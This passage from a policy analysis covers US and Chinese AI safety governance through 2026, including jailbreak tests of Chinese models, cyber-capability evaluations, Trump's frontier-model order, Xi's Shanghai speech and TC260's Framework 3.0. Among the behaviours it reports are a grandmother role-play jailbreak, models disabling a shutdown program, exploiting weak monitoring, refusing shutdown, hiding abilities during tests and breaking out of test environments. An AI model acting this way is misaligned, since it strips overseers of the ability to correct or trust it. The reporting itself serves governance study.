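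This is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic do under their policies, and it covers loss of control. The laboratory also applied the method to 18 Chinese and Western models. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or strategic deception, and most models crossed it for persuasion. The researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

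The laboratory reported that most models may have passed a biological warning line, even though it develops models itself and depends on the state, and so has some interest in reassuring results. A bigger weakness is that the results are old, especially for cyberattacks, where models improved greatly in the following year. The framework is also voluntary, and the CAC doesn't ask any company to use it before filing a model.

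### What outside tests found

Comparative tests measure both how much harm a model is capable of doing and how easily a user can get past its safeguards. A Chinese model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

In 2025, CAISI compared the safeguards on DeepSeek's models with those on American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 per cent. Yet R1-0528 was also the most heavily censored Chinese model in CAISI's tests. CAISI noted this later, when it found similar censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

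The China Media Project's jailbreak test of DeepSeek and Alibaba models later the same year fits this result. The testers asked the chatbots to play a grandmother telling bedtime stories, a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. In about five minutes, they got instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax, among other things. OpenAI closed the testers' accounts after a single attempt. The test had no stated sample size, and its author was arguing against the idea of Chinese leadership on AI, so it would be weak evidence on its own. But the China Media Project also cites DeepSeek's own technical papers, which report a jailbreak rate up to three times higher than for comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek says a separate risk-control system solves the problem, but such a system can protect the company's own website and not a copy of the model run elsewhere.

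The most informative recent test of capability is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model Moonshot released in July. The two institutes gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measured how far it got towards a working attack on each. They also tested it in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on the browser flaws, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

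| Measure | Chinese models | American models | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered after a jailbreak | DeepSeek R1-0528: 94% | 8% | CAISI |
| Score on browser flaws | Kimi K3: 32%; GLM-5.2: 24% | 76% on average | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Browser flaws that gave full control of the target | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Steps completed in the simulated network | Kimi K3: 17 of 32; GLM-5.2: 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 on average | UK AISI and CAISI |

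The last three rows show that the American models were more dangerous in skilled hands. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. CAISI (2026) had found the same gap in Z.ai's GLM-5.2 earlier in July, although it called that model's protections mixed rather than uniformly weak.

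CAISI has a conflict of interest. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, its tasks include assessing "adversary AI systems", and the US government wants other countries to buy American models. Still, some of its findings are inconvenient for Washington. It concluded that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same cyber skills as an Anthropic model from February, a US lead of only four months. The UK's AI Security Institute reached the same conclusion on its own narrow cyber tasks.

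### Can content tests grow into frontier tests?

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, are hopeful that the approval system could be extended to frontier risk. Chinese regulators already keep a register of models, demand documents from developers and set numerical pass marks. The researchers propose also requiring developers to write a frontier safety policy, with danger thresholds set in advance and the steps the company will take when a model reaches them. Developers would also have to test for catastrophic risk before filing, perhaps with the Shanghai laboratory's tests. Regulators could then refuse a model that failed, which California's officials cannot do.

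This is a good argument about what China could do, and its legal part is convincing, since adding a test to an existing review is easier than creating a review. The technical part is harder because testing for dangerous capabilities means finding out whether a model lets a beginner do what only an expert could do before, which may take biologists, simulated networks and weeks of work. The review also happens just before public launch, so it would miss dangers that arise during training or internal use, as they did in OpenAI's July incident. And it applies to services offered to the Chinese public, so people abroad can download an open-weight model and use it without dealing with the CAC.

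Regulators could have made this change since early 2024 but instead dropped weapons and self-replication from the standard. Support for the idea is growing among Chinese experts. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance and the option of shutting a system down. Specialists from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed, although the text does not represent their employers' positions. None of the listed contributors came from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models appear most often in the recent foreign tests.

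### Does being behind still make a model safer?

A second defence of Chinese practice is that models behind the frontier pose less danger and need fewer precautions. This argument was reasonable in 2024. If an American model had been available for a year without helping anyone build a weapon, a weaker Chinese model was unlikely to help anyone build one either.

The gap has since become short. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek estimated three to six months, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes. The importance of this lag depends on how dangerous the leading models were when it began. In April 2026, two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest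 jumps in cyber ability that the AI Security Institute had recorded. If the lag stays between three and eight months, Chinese models would reach that level between July and December 2026. Kimi K3's results show that it had not reached that level by July. CFR suggests that the gap may be widening because American companies use their own AI to speed up research.

A model can be dangerous without matching the best models. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released models had done so before, all of them closed, and the two best succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. They cautioned that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

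Comparing Chinese models with the best American ones is also a poor measure of their value to criminals, who want the strongest model that won't refuse. The closed American models are more capable, but they have safeguards and their developers can ban users. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, and Kimi K3 then beat it on the cyber tests. Chinese developers may therefore be months behind the overall frontier while releasing the most capable models that nobody can withdraw, so the second defence no longer holds for cyberattacks.

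Z.ai responds that small security teams and open-source software developers also need strong tools, and that a few closed companies should not control those tools. Open models do help defenders. The AI Security Institute also sees a benefit in the lag between closed and open models, because people with early access to closed models can strengthen their systems before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards, though they have less time to do so when the lag is shorter.

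The defence is more persuasive for loss of control. A system has to be very capable to escape its developer and stay free, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental ones from OpenAI, not Chinese ones. Still, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that, in tests by a Chinese AI-safety group, DeepSeek's latest model could switch off a program designed to stop it, take advantage of weak monitoring, and obey deceptive instructions when a task was long. The group also found better safety controls than in DeepSeek's earlier versions. DeepSeek will need to keep improving them as its models become more capable, because no Chinese regulator requires it to pass such a test.

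## January to June 2026: the Delhi summit and US testing of frontier models

In February 2026, the United States, Britain and China endorsed the declaration of the fourth summit in the series, held in New Delhi. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". Over the next few months, the Trump administration nevertheless began to vet the most capable American models, and at one point took two of them off the market. It acted because of Mythos, a new model from Anthropic, rather than anything governments had agreed at the summits.

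### The Delhi summit

*Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (Brookings, 2026), a first-hand account, reports that India opened the summit to about 300,000 people and describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The hosts chose seven themes: skills, access to AI for social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, shared AI resources, and economic growth and social good.

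The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as supporters. They described "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI as the foundation of public trust, and recognised the importance of technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the short document. The most practical item in the passage on trustworthy AI is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks that countries can adapt.

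The Delhi summit therefore moved further away from safety than Paris had. The Paris signatories had at least praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and mentioned safety several times. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, the White House science adviser, recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He repeated Vance's argument that a focus on safety protects large companies from competition, and added that it also shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He approved of the summits' new names but suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic, because United Nations forums still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

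Kratsios also repeated Washington's rejection of global AI governance, yet his government endorsed the declaration. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept international cooperation as long as it is voluntary. The endorsement also did not bind the United States to anything, since the declaration contains no duties.

Britain endorsed the Delhi text, although it is no clearer on governance or national security than the Paris one. That makes the government's stated reasons for not signing in Paris less convincing. Both decisions fit the suspicion that Britain wanted to stay close to the United States.

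China endorsed the declaration too, but did not use the summit to claim leadership on safety. One participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* said "Chinese participation was almost none". The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, which may be part of the reason.

Some work on frontier safety continued alongside the main event. Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report, and several panels discussed how to test models too capable for existing benchmarks. Companies made new promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026), the first concerned data on real-world AI use. At the Seoul summit, companies had promised to decide which risks would stop them from releasing a model.

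### How Mythos changed the debate in Washington

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's own developers, including some in every major operating system. Because attackers could use the model to find and exploit such flaws before they were repaired, Anthropic did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to the US government and selected technology companies and banks so that they could fix important software before other developers built similar models.

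The announcement came shortly after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the department use its models for every lawful purpose. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models while others worked to give agencies more access to Mythos. On 17 April, the Associated Press (2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, would meet Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Wiles had listened to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared what Mythos could do to the financial system, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

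Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent had become the leading advocate of a stronger response and privately complained about slow progress. His leading role helps explain why the debate centred on cyberattacks. A finance minister has an obvious reason to worry about a model that can break into banks, and less reason to think about pathogens or an AI system that resists its developers.

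On 5 May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow it to examine models before release, including in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure the model's full capabilities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

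Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) overstates the contrast between these steps and the administration's first year, which it describes as the dismantling of every meaningful safety effort Biden had built. CAISI had kept testing throughout, and the May agreements were renegotiated versions of existing partnerships. But the administration's politics did change, and the White House was also considering a formal government review of new models, an idea close to what Trump's officials had mocked a year earlier.

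The White House was already controlling one model informally. When Anthropic wanted to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. Kahn (2026) called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but the government did not scrutinise OpenAI's plans in the same way.

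### Beijing's response and the May summit

Chinese officials at first treated the claims about Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for denying technology to China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that officials later came to fear American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks, infrastructure and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this gave Beijing an incentive to agree on rules about misuse and crisis communication. Beijing also wanted to deploy AI agents quickly, so it was likely to pursue guardrails and faster adoption at the same time.

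Washington had its own reasons to involve China. Geopolitechs explains that reviewing the strongest US models before release would delay American developers and let Chinese developers catch up. Restricting those models would also achieve little if terrorists or criminals could get equivalent ones from China.

However, many Chinese analysts doubted that the United States, which restricted China's access to chips, wanted to cooperate for the sake of safety. Some worried that joint testing would let American intelligence study Chinese models, and others worried that a future Congress or president would abandon any deal. A two-country arrangement would also be hard to reconcile with Beijing's insistence that the United Nations should lead.

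Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. When reporters asked Trump which guardrails he and Xi had discussed, he answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The two governments signed nothing on the subject.

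The Chinese account was more general still. As Geopolitechs' *What Did the Trump–Xi Summit Actually Achieve?* (2026) notes, Beijing's first public answer about AI cooperation was that it supported open, inclusive and beneficial development. Four days after Trump left, a foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the spokesperson talked about promoting development and improving governance but named no danger. At this summit, the American side gave the more specific warning about AI, which is the opposite of what the reversal claim would suggest.

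The agenda had also narrowed. Before the summit, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the talks could cover models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons and attacks by non-state actors, but Bessent announced only talks on non-state actors. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the new talks did not seem to cover China's military and cyber use of AI. They did not seem to cover American use either, though this was what had alarmed Beijing about Mythos. The two governments had chosen the danger that was easiest to discuss, because neither had to accept limits on itself.

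### The order of 2 June

#### The withdrawn draft

Trump had planned to sign an executive order on 21 May on testing frontier models, and had invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called Trump that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models, made similar calls. "I really thought that could have been a blocker", Trump said of the order, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

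The draft would have let developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 90 days before sharing them with other partners. Sacks feared that this voluntary arrangement would work like a licence, and that a later president could make it compulsory. Ninety days is a long time in an industry that had recently released six models within three months. But Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the government would have tested, had indicated that they supported the plan.

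In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) thought the draft about as mild as a serious response could be. They warned that if it were dropped, government officials would still get involved in frontier AI, but through private channels and on terms they set case by case. The treatment of Mythos already supported this warning.

On the other side of Trump's party, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked him to require tests and government approval before AI models were released. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its figure warrants some caution.

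#### What Trump signed

On 2 June, Trump signed a nearly identical text. The main change was that the 90 days had become 30, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found by comparing the two. Much of the order concerns the defence of government networks and a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. The part on frontier models, in the text of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

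1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA, which collects foreign communications intelligence, decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still under development.
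3. The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their systems early.

A further clause rules out using this part of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

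Suppose a developer plans to share a new model with a group of banks on 1 October. In August it asks the NSA about the model and learns that the order covers it. The developer can then let the government examine the model from 1 September. If the testers find that the model can break into the control systems of power stations, they can warn the operators and suggest who should get access first. The order does not let them delay the release, and the developer could have skipped the process without a penalty.

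The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be weeks or months before a public launch. If the developer agrees, the government could therefore have more than 30 days to study a model before the public can use it.

Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had welcomed Vance's speech in Paris, called it a win for the military-industrial complex and wrote of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". The law firm Ropes & Gray also thought the voluntary terms could become mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out while its competitors take part may face informal pressure.

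### Restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

In June the government went further than the order and restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, another advanced Anthropic model. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes the measure as export controls that took both models off the market for weeks. The government later restored access, according to NCUSCR (2026), an American organisation that promotes contact with China. Officials and members of Congress continued to consider licences and other ways to keep the strongest American models from China.

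OpenAI later agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. It may have chosen this freely or felt pressured by what had just happened to its rival.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that often criticises the Trump administration, concluded in September that the government had created a "secret, de facto licensing system". There is good evidence for "de facto licensing", because the White House had stopped Anthropic from adding companies to Glasswing and then removed two of the company's models from sale. Biden's order never gave officials comparable power over releases. "Secret" is also fair, since the government had not published the voluntary framework that the June order required. Members of Congress were demanding it, and others had sued to obtain it.

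The word "system" is more doubtful, because a licensing system applies the same test to every applicant. The government had treated GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos differently even though their abilities were similar, and Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Decisions also went through personal contacts. Axios reported that Amazon took its safety concerns about Anthropic to Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. The officials may have had sound technical reasons for each decision, but outsiders cannot check them. Platformer notes that critics fear an administration with this power could hold back models for political reasons or demand unrelated favours.

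#### The exemption for Chinese open-weight models

The Center for American Progress also reports that the framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. American models therefore faced more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones. This is partly because the government cannot test a Chinese model before release unless its developer cooperates, or recall an open-weight model afterwards. It could, however, have restricted American companies' use of these models. It reportedly considered acting against the models after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, but American technology companies objected.

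The exemption leaves a gap in the policy. In July the government was holding back the stronger tools and letting weaker ones through. But Chinese developers were only months behind, so unless China adopted similar restrictions, the American ones could do little more than give defenders extra time.

### How much of frontier safety returned

By the summer of 2026, the American government was examining unreleased models for dangerous abilities and had interfered with their release. This policy was stronger than Biden's on cyberattacks, but it was weaker on other dangers and had a weaker legal basis. China's review of chatbots had almost the opposite strengths.

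| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | China's chatbot review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory for developers | Yes | No | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, software attacks, influence over events, self-replication | Cyberattacks | Mainly forbidden, discriminatory or unlawful content |
| What the government gets | Reports, including test results | Access to the model | A safety assessment and filing |
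| Criteria | Published | Classified | Published |
| Power to refuse a release | No | No, though officials used other means | Yes |

The comparison counts against the strong form of the reversal claim. In June 2026, the US government still talked about dominance and opportunity, but it also tested models for a severe danger that Chinese regulators did not require developers to test for. The table leaves out CAISI's agreements with developers, which can cover other threats to national security. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons continued under these agreements, outside the June order.

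The secrecy is partly justified, because classified tests can draw on what intelligence agencies know about real attacks, and a developer cannot train a model to pass a test it has never seen. However, Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will count as covered, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria. Foreign companies may also refuse to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. The choice of the NSA also creates a conflict of interest, because an agency that spies on foreign networks may have reasons to keep a software flaw secret rather than get it fixed.

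Loss of control remained the largest omission. The benchmarks, like Britain's self-replication tests, measure what a model can do but not whether it would act against instructions. The order also relies on developers to submit their models and ties the period of government access to a planned release, so it could miss dangers from internal use like those in OpenAI's July incident.

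## July to September 2026: Xi's Shanghai speech and the dispute over slowing down

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping mentioned the danger of losing control of AI in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Six weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an order that left out this danger. In September, the head of Anthropic called for frontier AI development to slow down, but neither the Chinese nor the US government took up the idea.

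### Xi's four points

Xi had never before spoken in person at the conference. Outsiders knew his earlier views on AI mainly from summaries of Politburo meetings, but this time the government published the whole speech in Chinese and English. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he made four points about what countries should do:

1. stay open and encourage innovation, including through open-source technology;
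2. be more aware of risks and keep AI "secure and controllable";
3. respect the diversity of civilisations;
4. improve global governance, with an important role for the United Nations and more help for developing countries.

Xi's speech put safety second, after innovation. In a DigiChina forum on the speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote that Chinese leaders had tended to leave safety until last or mention it briefly among other subjects. Xi had also given safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days earlier. But his new promises in Shanghai were about spreading AI. China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places, build centres for applying AI with six regional blocs, and bring a weather-warning system to 30 countries.

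In the second point, Xi asked countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks". These match two of TC260's three classes of risk, the inherent and the derivative. In the framework that TC260 published two months later, derivative risks include AI escaping human control. If Xi was using the words in the committee's sense, he meant both flaws in models and loss of control. He separately mentioned misuse, which TC260 treats mostly as an application risk. He gave no examples of inherent or secondary risks, so this reading depends on the match in vocabulary.

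Xi also said that AI must always be under human control, as Chinese officials had been saying since 2023. Near the end of the speech, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against "loss of control" (*shikong*). Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. He had used similar language at a Politburo session in January, but about future technologies in general.

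Arcesati thought Xi probably meant AI systems that misbehave. She doubted that the speech showed concern about alignment as international researchers understand it, although its reference to inherent risks could hint at it. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. People could lose control in that sense without any AI system resisting them, for example if officials let software make their decisions.

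The English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the passage on human control but omits the sentence on loss of control. The ministry shortened the whole closing section, so the omission may mean little. Still, the ministry did not consider the sentence essential for foreign readers, which is odd if the sentence was mainly meant to impress them.

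Xi did not explain how his first two points fit together. Open-source release puts a model beyond its developer's control. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, its most powerful open-weight model, to coincide with the conference. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China concluded that Beijing was not ready to give up open source despite its safety concerns. She expected the government to respond with more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish.

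Xi ended his point on safety by asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Fortune (2026) linked this to the American-led restrictions that keep advanced technology from China. Xi was therefore warning about two dangers in the same point, harm from AI and harm from states that withhold technology in the name of security. An American plan for safer AI that relied on export controls would address the first danger but, in his terms, be an example of the second.

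### The Chair's Statement and the new organisation

The conference hosts also issued a 15-point statement, which Jiemian published as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). They began with innovation, adoption and open source, and turned to security in the seventh point, where they repeated Xi's language on human control and emergency response almost word for word.

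In the eighth point, which was more specific, the hosts warned that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. They asked the world's leading AI companies to carry out research "with prudence", build guardrails into their models and deploy frontier models safely. Most of the companies with the strongest models were American, so the request burdened China's own developers less than it might seem. The hosts also asked for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, and for global crisis mechanisms in case terrorists or criminals misuse AI.

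This was more than the signatories had said about frontier AI in Paris or Delhi, and it resembled the Bletchley countries' view that developers of unusually powerful systems have a special responsibility. But the hosts did not mention biological weapons, testing before release or thresholds for severe risk. The chair's statement also imposed no duties on the more than 100 countries and organisations that attended.

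During the conference, governments signed the agreement that created the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. WAICO is based in Shanghai, operates outside the United Nations system and has 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, according to Caixin Global (2026). Its stated mandate is to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by helping poor countries develop AI and strengthen their capacity "in innovation, application and governance", which is quite different from the safety role that Geopolitechs had predicted. Safety could come under governance, and TC260 has since named WAICO as a platform for cooperation on safety, but the mandate does not include testing models.

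### The call for pacing

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means limiting the speed of frontier AI development so that safeguards can keep up. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The number of signatories soon passed 1,300. According to the blogger Willison, they included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies.

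The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. As thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, this was a request to prepare for coordination. One reason for the cautious wording is that companies might agree on the danger but disagree about whether it was time to slow down.

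Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signatories wanted a government involved. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by competing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all held back. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the frontier advances anyway. If every company slows down, none falls behind, but each has a reason to cheat. Companies therefore need a way to check on one another, and a government can make the limits binding. The same reasoning applies to countries, except that no government has authority over them.

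#### Amodei's essay

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown and gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build stronger AI, which then speeds up the next round. He wrote that this had made progress much faster since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He said he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not show how he had arrived at these figures.

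Amodei also addressed the old objection to slowing down that nobody knows what to do with the extra time. He said he had found it convincing in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models show such behaviour, so researchers can study it directly. He thought that even one or two more years, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

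His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, and examines training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
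- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step fills a gap in existing laws. California's SB 53 and China's chatbot review both depend heavily on what developers choose to report, but inspectors working inside a laboratory might notice an escape during training, months before any release.

#### The demand to slow China

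Amodei said democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their companies' lead over China, according to a Reuters report quoted by Chen Qingrui (2026) of the Global Times in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. He also wanted Washington to slow China's progress, including by keeping US restrictions on advanced chips. Yet he accepted that pacing AI development worldwide "will require cooperation with China", as ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

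The restrictions matter so much to the plan because they would let American laboratories slow down without losing their lead. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and spend four extra months on safety. If Chinese laboratories continue at full speed, the lead falls to two months. If chip restrictions also delay the Chinese laboratories by four months, the lead stays at six. To an American official, this makes caution acceptable, but to a Chinese official it looks like a request to be held back so that a competitor can take its time.

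*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei within a day. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed slowing down. Laboratories would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if they slowed down, but they also stood to gain, since rules that bind everyone protect the companies already in front. Critics in the West also thought the plan was too kind to Beijing. Leavy (2026) called it "a gift to China" in UnHerd.

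### 14 September 2026

On the Monday after Amodei's essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, described Amodei's proposals as a Cold War playbook for AI. In the remarks that ABC News and the Global Times quoted, Guo objected to the hostility towards China, but did not deny that advanced AI was dangerous or say whether its development should slow down.

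On the same day, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He also wrote on social media that the United States was leading China and everyone else. A day earlier he had blamed "very negative forces" for warnings about things that would not happen, and said that whoever wins the AI race "wins". He did say he wanted guardrails. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also accepted the need for them, but said Congress would not take the lead on regulating AI safety.

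The two governments dismissed the same proposal for different reasons. Trump dismissed the most serious danger, while Guo objected to how an American executive wanted to deal with it. Trump's words were also more dismissive than his government's policy, since CAISI was still testing unreleased models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons.

Also on 14 September, TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, as Xinhua reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The document was not Beijing's answer to Amodei, since TC260 had released version 2.0 in the same week of 2025 and could not have written and translated about 130 pages in a weekend. It is still useful for comparison because it shows what Chinese technical officials thought about AI risk before the quarrel began.

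### Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI has already shown signs of accelerating its own development, as models learn to optimise and improve themselves. It raises the possibility that the speed and direction of the technology could exceed what people can predict and control, and calls for vigilance. Amodei had given this danger as his first reason for slowing down. Version 2.0, published a year earlier, had treated a sudden leap in AI's intelligence as something that might happen, whereas version 3.0 describes self-improvement as a trend already under way.

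On the next page, the drafters call promoting AI innovation "the first task" (*diyi yaowu*). In the same sentence, they give development and security equal weight, make preventing risk the framework's starting point and aim, and support research into shared guidelines for catastrophic risks. An official could quote that sentence to support almost any policy. But innovation is the only goal the drafters explicitly rank, and they do not propose slowing development in response to self-improving AI. Their first principle is to be tolerant towards research while acting promptly against risks, including risks to human survival.

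The main additions to version 2.0 are:

- **AI agents.** There is a new section on agents with excessive permissions, stolen credentials, hijacked tools or corrupted memories, and a new appendix on managing these risks.
- **Robots and other machines.** The drafters discuss sensors that attackers can fool, injuries to people, emotional dependence, and faults that spread through a group of machines.
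- **Attacks that nobody ordered.** They warn that an agent with a legitimate task may decide to attack another system in order to complete it.
- **Evidence of misbehaviour.** They describe models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores.
- **Regulatory sandboxes.** Companies would be able to try out new technology under supervision, with some room for mistakes.

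The break-out in the fourth item closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face, though TC260 names no company. The drafters also saw that if a model recognises a test and hides what it can do, a regulator can no longer use the result to judge whether the model is safe. American, British and Chinese reviewers would all have this problem.

TC260 has not changed its risk grading to match these concerns. As under version 2.0, an unreleased model could still get a low grade, even though the drafters now describe a model that did damage before release.

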